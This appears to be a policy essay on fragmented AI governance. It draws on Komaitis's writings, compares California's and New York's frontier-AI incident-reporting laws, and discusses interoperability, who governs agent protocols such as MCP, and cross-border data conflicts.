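Early internet governance had an advantage that AI governance lacks. In his February 2026 essay, Komaitis notes that systems that ignored the internet's protocols "simply failed to interoperate". Suppose a network in Kenya starts addressing its packets in its own format. Its neighbours' equipment cannot read the addresses, so the network's users lose contact with the rest of the world almost at once, without a court ruling or an official penalty. The network that departed from the standard suffers most of the disruption, and can end it by returning to the common format.

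If Kenya passed an AI law unlike any other country's, the same models would still run on the same servers. Kenya would suffer only if companies responded, for instance by withdrawing a product, and that would depend on how strict the law was and how much the market was worth to them. It might even gain if loose rules attracted investment. Loose rules could also harm other countries, for example if criminals used a poorly guarded model to attack computers abroad. The incentive that kept networks on common protocols is therefore weak for AI law, and countries may even have an incentive to diverge.

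Komaitis has come to accept much of the difference between AI and the internet. In *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, Komaitis (2026) described an early internet whose decentralised design resisted central control. Six months later, in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) wrote that the lesson for AI is not to recreate the IETF or ICANN, because AI has "a far more concentrated architecture".

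He now also draws on the history of internet security. In 1988 a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet, and the first response was uncoordinated. Experts set up the CERT Coordination Center to handle such incidents, but it did not become a global authority. Different countries and industries formed their own response teams, and in 1990 a body called FIRST gave them a way to exchange information.

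This comparison fits AI better than the one with protocols. A flaw in one network could threaten thousands of others, so the teams had a reason to cooperate whether or not they shared a technical format. A dangerous flaw in an AI model can give governments a similar reason. An AI company may still prefer to keep an embarrassing incident quiet, which is one reason to make reporting compulsory.

### One incident and two deadlines

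California and New York both require developers to report "critical safety incidents" but set different deadlines. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
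| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027 that it lost control of a model and that someone was injured as a result. The danger has passed, so the 24-hour rule does not apply. New York's deadline is 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 February, and California's is Tuesday 16 February. The developer can meet both deadlines by sending the same text to both states by 9 a.m. on Thursday, because they define an incident the same way and require the same four things: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the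 developer's internal use of the model.

New York's reporting period may also start earlier, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it. If the developer strongly suspects an incident on 1 February but confirms it only on 8 February, New York may still require a report by 4 February. California's 15 days might run from either date, depending on what counts as discovery. The early report meets California's deadline in both cases, and both laws let the developer amend it later.

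A company can fulfil all such cumulative duties, often by following the strictest. Duties are contradictory when obeying one law means breaking another, as when one country demands data that a second country forbids the company to hand over. The company then has to break one of the laws or leave one of the markets. Komaitis's phrase "uncoordinated and often conflicting" covers both kinds of duty, but only contradictory duties conflict in the strict sense.

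Complying with many sets of rules still costs money, even when the rules don't conflict. New York also requires large developers to file a statement that names their main owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the new office's costs. A company that faced fifty such regimes would need a large legal department.

New York's law resembles California's because New York changed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She then agreed on amendments with the legislature that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The safety frameworks and transparency reports the two states require are now identical, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to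 Align More Closely with California* notes. Governments can therefore align their rules by copying each other, without a new international body. But this was an easy case, since two states in one country were regulating the same few companies. Both laws also let state officials accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict, whereas the European Union and China have no common government whose rule they could both accept.

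Neither law creates the kind of exchange that Komaitis admires in FIRST. New York's office may pass reports to other government bodies but does not have to. California's law lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients, but not foreign governments, which may therefore never learn of a flaw reported there.

### From "engine" to "no longer sufficient"

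Komaitis was losing confidence in internet governance even as he recommended it as a guide for AI. In April 2023, he wrote in a submission to the United Nations on its planned *Global Digital Compact* that on the internet "no group is more important than another". He warned that states would fragment the network if they made all the decisions.

Komaitis was still defending the multistakeholder model in July 2025, when he submitted a statement in his personal capacity to WSIS+20, the United Nations' twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. In the statement, *The multistakeholder model is the engine that powers the internet*, he called the model the engine of "a healthy Internet". He also asked governments to fund the Internet Governance Forum, which holds non-binding discussions of internet policy, and to make it permanent.

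Pielemeier and colleagues report that the review made the forum permanent. Yet in February 2026 Komaitis wrote that multistakeholder governance was "no longer sufficient" and that its institutions would survive "only as guilds serving larger power systems". He said decisions would instead be made in national security councils, trade negotiations and boardrooms.

The difference is partly due to his audience, since at the United Nations he was defending the model against governments that might want to replace it. He still rejected a state monopoly in 2026, and the model can be necessary without being enough. But his 2023 claim that no group matters more than another is incompatible with his later view of the United States as the internet's hidden sovereign. By October 2026 he no longer wanted an equal seat for everyone in AI governance. He wrote that the aim was to ensure that "no single actor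 controls the knowledge needed to govern AI".

The February essay proposes four remedies for the internet, but the powers Komaitis wants to restrain include American control over AI models and chips.

- **Layered sovereignty.** Technical bodies would keep their autonomy over protocols, within political and legal limits. Powerful states would accept formal limits on how they use infrastructure, law and companies for their own ends.
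- **Diffusion of control.** No single actor should combine control of infrastructure, legal jurisdiction, dominant platforms and influence over standards.
- **Responsibility in proportion to influence.** Those who shape outcomes most would have the heaviest obligations. Platforms would answer to outside oversight as well as to their users, and states that benefit from global infrastructure would be subject to its rules.
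- **Predictability.** Governments and companies would use their power according to known rules, so that others could plan.

### Who would enforce the remedies?

Komaitis cites Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, to argue that a commons needs credible enforcement. He does not say who would provide it. He models layered sovereignty on international trade law, under which states keep their sovereignty but accept constraints. Trade law is an awkward precedent, however, because it depends on the cooperation of the states it is meant to restrain. In December 2019, the World Trade Organization's appeals body became unable to hear new cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges.

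Companies are easier to bind than governments. The attorneys general of California and New York can seek penalties, and both states impose extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a simple way to match responsibility to influence. Voluntary schemes are weaker. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that a new American industry accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Komaitis made a similar complaint about company promises in 2023.

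But the state laws do not restrain the federal government. Both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and California's does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. No state could have overruled the June 2026 export order, a federal decision of the kind Komaitis had in mind.

The United States is unlikely to give up its advantages voluntarily, so the most practical way to diffuse control is for other countries to build their own clouds, chips and models. But that is close to the sovereignty policy Komaitis expects to make the internet more brittle. Predictability looks more achievable, because a government can publish its rules and follow them without an outside enforcer, and its companies gain if foreign customers trust them. However, the government could change its rules at any time, so this would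 be weaker protection than the formal limits he wants.

### The case for embracing fragmentation

If nobody can enforce common rules, perhaps governments should stop trying to write them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* treats global AI governance as a goal abandoned in 2025. It calls fragmentation a new reality and predicts that the companies that learn to navigate it will shape AI's future. It argues that the important decisions will arise where people use AI, such as in banks, hospitals, drug laboratories and city governments. Since each use has its own risks, a single set of rules would fit badly.

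This argument is persuasive for many everyday uses of AI, because a regulator who understands lending can judge an AI credit score better than a global AI body could. It is less persuasive for dangers that come from the model itself, such as help with a cyberattack, because these extend beyond the bank or country that adopted the model.

The best reply is that differing rules could hurt small countries most. Fritz and Giardini, who oversee a Swiss project called the Digital Policy Alert, counted more than 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers in a single year. They find that governments agree on principles but diverge when they put them into practice, and warn that companies may leave out whole markets instead of working through each country's rules. A company would be reluctant to abandon the European Union but might readily skip a small African country. Fragmentation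 could then recreate the divide that Komaitis's second lesson was meant to prevent. However, their count of regulatory activity does not show how many markets companies have left.

Governments could also keep many separate bodies but connect them. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, prefer a "network of networks" to a central authority, because duplicate efforts work as natural experiments and the others can continue if one fails. They see the internet as evidence that self-organised governance can last, but warn that AI raises much broader policy questions than connecting computers does. Their position is close to what Komaitis argued in October 2026. They accept different institutions and rules, but not the lack of coordination he complained about in 2023.

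### Bekele's case against ICANN

Sophia Bekele thinks even the internet's own institutions are a poor example to follow. Her organisation, DotConnectAfrica, applied to run the .africa domain and challenged ICANN's handling of the application through its Independent Review Process, in which outside panels examine complaints against ICANN's board. In *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, Bekele (2026) says her side won a finding that the board had broken its own bylaws, but that a procedural rule later kept her side's evidence of staff misconduct from going to trial.

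Bekele concludes from a pattern across more than a dozen cases that ICANN lets outsiders take part and even win without giving them a meaningful remedy. In one case, an applicant won its review and was awarded $235,000 in fees, but still did not get the domains it wanted. She adds that ICANN's narrow technical role never prepared it to govern something that affects elections, jobs and war.

Bekele was a party to the dispute, so her account of the .africa case is one side's version. She was replying to Mok, who answered that he had never meant to offer ICANN as a model for AI. He argued that civil society had a place in ICANN from the beginning and does not have one in AI governance. Komaitis can give much the same answer, since he does not want to copy ICANN either.

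That reply addresses the charge of copying ICANN but not her complaint about remedies. Komaitis's three lessons would give more people a voice, but Bekele's cases suggest that people can be heard, win the argument and still lose. Pielemeier and colleagues, who are much friendlier to the multistakeholder model, also report persistent criticism of WSIS for producing dialogue without tangible results or accountability.

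The new AI laws give outsiders even less recourse than ICANN, which had a panel where Bekele could bring a case. In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties over missing or false safety disclosures, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. New York's law creates no private right of action, so a member of the public who believes a developer hid an incident can report it to the state but cannot sue under the law.

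## Interoperability as his answer, and its limits

In 2026 Komaitis offered interoperability as a way for rival states to stay connected without first agreeing on their laws. The word has two meanings in AI policy. Technical interoperability means that systems from different makers can work together and replace one another. For example, a hospital's booking software could work with either of two companies' AI models. Regulatory interoperability means that different jurisdictions' rules overlap enough for one product or one piece of evidence to satisfy several of them. Canada and Japan, for instance, might both accept the same safety audit from a company.

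Technical and regulatory interoperability can exist without each other. Two countries with identical AI laws could both depend on a single supplier, and a hospital could switch models easily even if no two governments regulated them alike. Komaitis's proposals are almost all about technical interoperability.

### Connected but captive

In *How the Internet Can Survive an Era of Rivalry and Fragmentation*, Komaitis (2026) admits that people rarely defined "open", "global" and "interoperable" precisely. The vagueness was useful while governments expected their systems to converge, because each could read its own aims into the words. Governments no longer expect convergence, so he redefines all three terms.

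Openness now means that everyone can use infrastructure and protocols on the same terms, that newcomers can challenge established companies, and that outsiders can see how platforms and standards bodies use their power. A global internet is one that keeps working across countries with different laws and values. Interoperability is the ability of systems, markets and communities to interact "without being absorbed or subordinated".

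The new definition of openness fixes a problem in his 2023 paper, which counted any constraint on openness as fragmentation even though he supported the Digital Markets Act. Under the 2026 definition, the Act makes the internet more open because it helps newcomers compete. He also now accepts a kind of digital sovereignty that lets governments take part in the global network without undermining it.

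Komaitis does not expect a clean break into isolated national networks, because the economic and technical reasons to stay connected are too strong. Governments that want control can choose what he calls "managed closure", in which they stay connected but set conditions on who gets access and influence. Companies can create dependence through small incompatibilities. For example, a cloud provider might add useful features that work only with its own software, until a customer who relies on them cannot leave without rebuilding everything. The customer is then "functionally captive", but the Internet Society's five properties would not reveal this, since the customer's network still exchanges packets normally.

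He illustrates the politics of incompatibility with railways. Spain, Russia and parts of Eastern Europe built tracks of a different width from their neighbours'. Komaitis says they did so deliberately, to limit cross-border traffic, protect domestic markets and, in some cases, hinder an invasion. Where two widths met, passengers had to change trains and workers had to move freight between wagons. The example shows how a technical detail can serve political ends, but it is a poor example of captivity because a different gauge keeps a neighbour's trains out, while a captive customer is connected and cannot leave.

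His telegraph example is closer. Britain used its hold over the cables to control communication with its colonies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report for a Montreal research centre, gives a history that makes the example less helpful to his case. European states agreed on voluntary telegraph standards in 1865, and within a decade direct lines linked the continent's main economic centres. In August 1914 Britain cut Germany's undersea cables, and in 1917 it intercepted the Zimmermann telegram, a German diplomatic message sent over cables Britain controlled. Common standards had let the telegraph networks work together but had not changed who owned the cables.

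### The ability to choose, adapt and leave

Six weeks before that essay, Komaitis had applied the idea to AI with Eileen Donahoe, a former US special envoy for digital freedom. Donahoe and Komaitis (2026), in *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards*, define sovereignty as agency, "the ability to choose, adapt, and exit". They write mainly for middle powers, countries with capable public services but too little influence to dominate AI markets. They argue that such a country needs to be able to connect, audit and, if necessary, replace the models it buys, but does not need to train a leading model of its own. The article is about states that have too little control, whereas the three traps that Komaitis and his co-authors described in 2024 mostly threatened states that took too much.

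Donahoe and Komaitis make six recommendations to governments:

1. Take part in the bodies that write AI standards, and coordinate this work across ministries.
2. Require open interfaces, modular design and portability in public contracts.
3. Regulate the layers that a government can already reach: how models connect to other systems, how people oversee them, and how software coordinates their work, which is called orchestration.
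4. Prepare domestic data in formats that any model can use, in secure exchanges that the authors call "refineries".
5. Form blocs with neighbouring or like-minded countries, so that global suppliers cannot ignore their requirements.
6. Pay for open-source orchestration software and middleware, the software that sits between a model and the systems it works with.

### A health ministry changes supplier

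Donahoe and Komaitis write that a government is dependent, not sovereign, if it cannot move its health systems to another provider without prohibitive cost. In a hypothetical example, a health ministry uses company A's model in 60 hospitals to draft referral letters and book specialist appointments, and it wants to switch to company B.

The ministry's most useful data is a set of 200,000 referral letters that doctors corrected. Company A used them to fine-tune its model. If the ministry followed the fourth recommendation and kept the letters and corrections in an open format, company B can train on them too. If they exist only in A's own format, B may have to start from raw records. Even with an open format, the ministry can take the examples to B but not A's fine-tuned model, so it must pay for the training again.

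Each hospital's software sends requests through A's interface. If engineers need ten working days to rewrite this connection in each hospital, the switch will take 600 days of work. Under the sixth recommendation, the hospitals would send their requests to one shared middleware program, which would translate them for whichever model the ministry had chosen. Engineers would then rewrite one connection instead of 60. The second recommendation would help by requiring A to provide an open interface from the start.

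The ministry also needs logs of what the model received, what it suggested and who approved the result. Suppose a hospital wrongly marks an urgent referral as routine in March, the ministry switches from A to B in June, and the patient complains in October. Without A's logs, the ministry might be unable to tell whether the model or the doctor made the mistake. Under the third recommendation, the government could require every supplier to keep logs in a common form and hand them over. The ministry could also use old cases to test B's model before the switch.

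Finally, the model works as an agent that can operate other software to check waiting lists and book appointments. B must rebuild these connections if A made them only for its own agent, but B's model can use the same ones if they follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. The ministry must still decide what the new agent may do without human approval, because two models may use the same tools differently.

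The first and fifth recommendations would do little for this switch but could make the next one easier. The ministry's engineers might ask a standards body to add a log entry recording which doctor approved a booking. A supplier would find it harder to ignore this demand from ten countries than from one.

Switching model suppliers is harder than swapping railway wagons of the same gauge, because a new model may fit the interface and still write bad referral letters. Testing the new model could therefore take longer than connecting it. *Sovereign AI*, a position paper from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (Perino and Canton Ferrer, 2026), proposes mapping a system's dependencies, along with the cost and time of moving to each feasible alternative. Komaitis could use this to measure how locked into its current suppliers one system is, but not how fragmented the whole internet is.

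### Who controls the agent protocols?

Donahoe and Komaitis warn that control over how agents connect increasingly means control over the whole market. They are encouraged that open protocols are moving to neutral bodies, which is partly true of MCP. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 and gave it in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The eight top-tier members that the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) named at its launch were all American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By October 2026 it had 305 members, among them the US standards agency NIST, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

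A second protocol, A2A, joined the foundation in August 2026. MCP connects an agent to tools and databases, while A2A lets agents from different makers find each other and hand over tasks, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

Joining the foundation does not give a member a vote on MCP's design. Its board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project runs its own technical work, as the Model Context Protocol (2025) team announced when MCP joined. MCP's governance rules give two lead maintainers the final say. They can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers who vote on proposals. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to these rules, although two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve them. One of the two, Den Delimarsky, was working at Anthropic when he took the post in April 2026, according to the Model Context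 Protocol (2026) team. An Amazon engineer joined the core maintainers at the same time.

Individuals hold these posts, so no company or government has a reserved seat. A ministry that wanted influence over MCP would have to employ engineers who earned a role by contributing, which is harder than sending a delegate to a meeting.

The open licence gives users more protection than the governance rules do. Anyone may copy the specification and continue it independently, so Washington could not withdraw MCP from foreign users as it withdrew Fable 5. But an independent version would be useful only if enough toolmakers adopted it. Changes to an open standard can also create work for its users. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* reports that the July 2026 version of MCP broke with earlier practice, especially for systems that run across many servers. A national health service might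 therefore have to rework its connections even if it kept the same supplier.

### What portability cannot fix

Mark Scott describes harder limits in DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders*, an August 2026 paper from the Atlantic Council, where Komaitis also works. Scott drew on two closed workshops held in May and June, each with 14 to 18 officials, academics, campaigners and company representatives. Microsoft supported the paper, and its representatives took part in the workshops. Scott chose the participants, and the paper presents the analysis as his alone.

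Workshop participants described interoperability as "hollow" when customers have no credible alternative. If only company A's model writes well in a ministry's language, the ministry gains little from the right to switch to another company's model.

Some participants also argued that portability cannot put data beyond the reach of foreign law. An American provider must obey American orders wherever it stores its data, so a ministry that moved from one American company to another would still be exposed to the same government. They therefore wanted providers to be European-owned. Others replied that requiring this would be expensive for ordinary cloud services, and that European providers were not yet available at a comparable scale.

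Scott recommends requiring European ownership or structural separation only for national security and core state functions, and relying on interoperability and portability elsewhere. This would leave much of the European market open to Microsoft, so Microsoft's funding is relevant. But Scott also clearly reports the point about legal reach, which goes against the company's interests.

His best evidence that technical solutions have limits comes from criminal investigations. The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026, lets law enforcement authorities order providers to hand over data directly, even if the provider is based outside the Union. But the US Stored Communications Act generally forbids American providers to disclose the content of communications directly to foreign governments. An American email company ordered by a French prosecutor to produce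 a suspect's messages would therefore have to break either American or European law.

The conflict also works in the other direction. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an American court's order to produce messages stored in Ireland does not by itself authorise the company to disclose personal data. Unless an international agreement or another legal basis applies, the company may be unable to comply.

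Unlike the overlapping incident reports in California and New York, these duties directly contradict each other. Even if both governments used the same file format for the messages, the company would have no lawful way to send them. Article 17 of the e-Evidence Regulation lets authorities weigh such conflicts, but it doesn't set how much each factor counts, and most participants doubted that it would achieve much. Without a better route, investigators must rely on requests between governments, which can take months.

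An agreement between the European Union and the United States under the American CLOUD Act could provide a lawful route, but participants said the talks had frozen for political reasons. Britain already has such an agreement. One participant called it heavily used and valuable, but restrictions that had looked minor, such as those on investigating the other country's nationals, became more of a problem in practice.

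### Aligning rules between countries

Faveri and colleagues studied how both rules and systems can work together. They compared four cases: nanotechnology, European environmental data, telecommunications and the internet. For each, they examined why people needed interoperability, the political and commercial conditions, who intervened, and what happened. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, paid for their report.

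The nanotechnology case shows why identical wording is not enough. In 2011 the European Commission recommended defining a nanomaterial as one in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Laboratories used different measuring techniques, so they could classify the same material differently. A project with 29 partners from 11 countries then evaluated more than 40 techniques and wrote 23 standard procedures, which laboratories in Europe and elsewhere adopted. AI rules could have the same problem. Two countries might both ban models that give substantial help with cyberattacks, yet disagree about whether a particular model does so because they test it differently.

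The internet's history supports Donahoe and Komaitis's advice on procurement. In the 1980s France and other European countries backed OSI, a rival to the internet's protocols. The US government adopted the internet protocols on its own networks and used its purchasing power to favour them, which helped them prevail over OSI. But the United States was an enormous customer, and a middle power would probably need to act with a bloc to have a similar effect.

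Faveri and colleagues conclude that rules should be adaptable, governments should agree early on definitions and measurements, trust should rest on verification, and engineers and regulators should work together. A shorter version, CEIMIA's *Policy Brief*, calls for audit results and certifications that are valid in several jurisdictions. The four cases suggest these lessons but are too few to show how often they hold. The researchers acknowledge that they concentrated on Europe and North America and that others might interpret the cases differently. The nanotechnology project also took place mainly within the European Union, so it is weak evidence about rivals such as the United States and China.

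Another approach leaves the rules different and maps the connections between them. *Decoding AI Governance* takes this approach. The non-profit Partnership on AI published it jointly with Microsoft as a first draft for comment. In the draft, an "anchor" is a document that provides a foundation for other rules, and a "hook" extends it to another area or level of detail. For example, the G7's voluntary reporting framework for AI developers could be an anchor for rules on risk management. The draft is a conceptual scheme, so it is not evidence that such maps reduce anyone's work.

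*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026) summarises a closed discussion of the draft in April. Participants thought a map could show companies when compliance with one framework largely satisfies another. They believed most differences between countries concerned language and infrastructure, not goals. That is plausible for risk-management frameworks but not for the dispute over criminal evidence, where each side wants its own law to decide who gets the data. A map also has no legal force, so a company still has to meet both sets of requirements until a regulator accepts one in place of the other.

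One participant suggested using "interoperability" only for technical systems and "compatibility" for laws, because people might otherwise present a political choice as a technical necessity. Komaitis blurred this distinction in March by relying on interoperability to keep both technological and political systems compatible.

### Belli's case for building alternatives

Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, has a similar idea of sovereignty but asks governments to do more. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, considers self-sufficiency impossible for most countries and asks instead whether a state can still make important choices, such as switching providers or adapting technology to local needs. He wants governments to invest in national laboratories, specialised models, public datasets and shared computing power so that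 there are alternatives to switch to. This answers the objection that switching rights mean little without them. Donahoe and Komaitis would fund data exchanges and middleware, but they do not propose funding rival models.

Belli is also more cautious about openness. He warns that large companies can build open components into their own products and keep most of the value, and that a country without people who can modify or audit open software remains dependent. In March, Komaitis presented open source as a counterweight to lock-in without this warning. One of Scott's workshop participants gave the example of a European government that tried a foreign open-source model and found biases it had not anticipated.

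The main obstacle to Belli's plan is cost. Several people at Scott's workshop thought that some national funding commitments were orders of magnitude too small to compete with the largest American cloud companies. Belli proposes that countries pool their resources, but concedes that such cooperation is hard to sustain between unequal partners. His plan also resembles the national building programmes that Komaitis expects to make the internet more brittle. Common standards would reduce that risk, because new suppliers could add to people's choices without cutting existing connections.

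### Which problems need politics?

Shared standards work best when both sides want to connect and lack only a common format. They can help the health ministry move its data, keep its hospital connections, read old logs and give a new agent the same tools. Audits also require a political decision, because engineers can agree on a test but a regulator must decide to accept a foreign result. Creating a second supplier takes investment, and when two governments claim the same data, only governments can settle whose order a company must obey.

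Portable systems could not have stopped the June 2026 export order either, but they might have let a ministry replace Fable 5 sooner.
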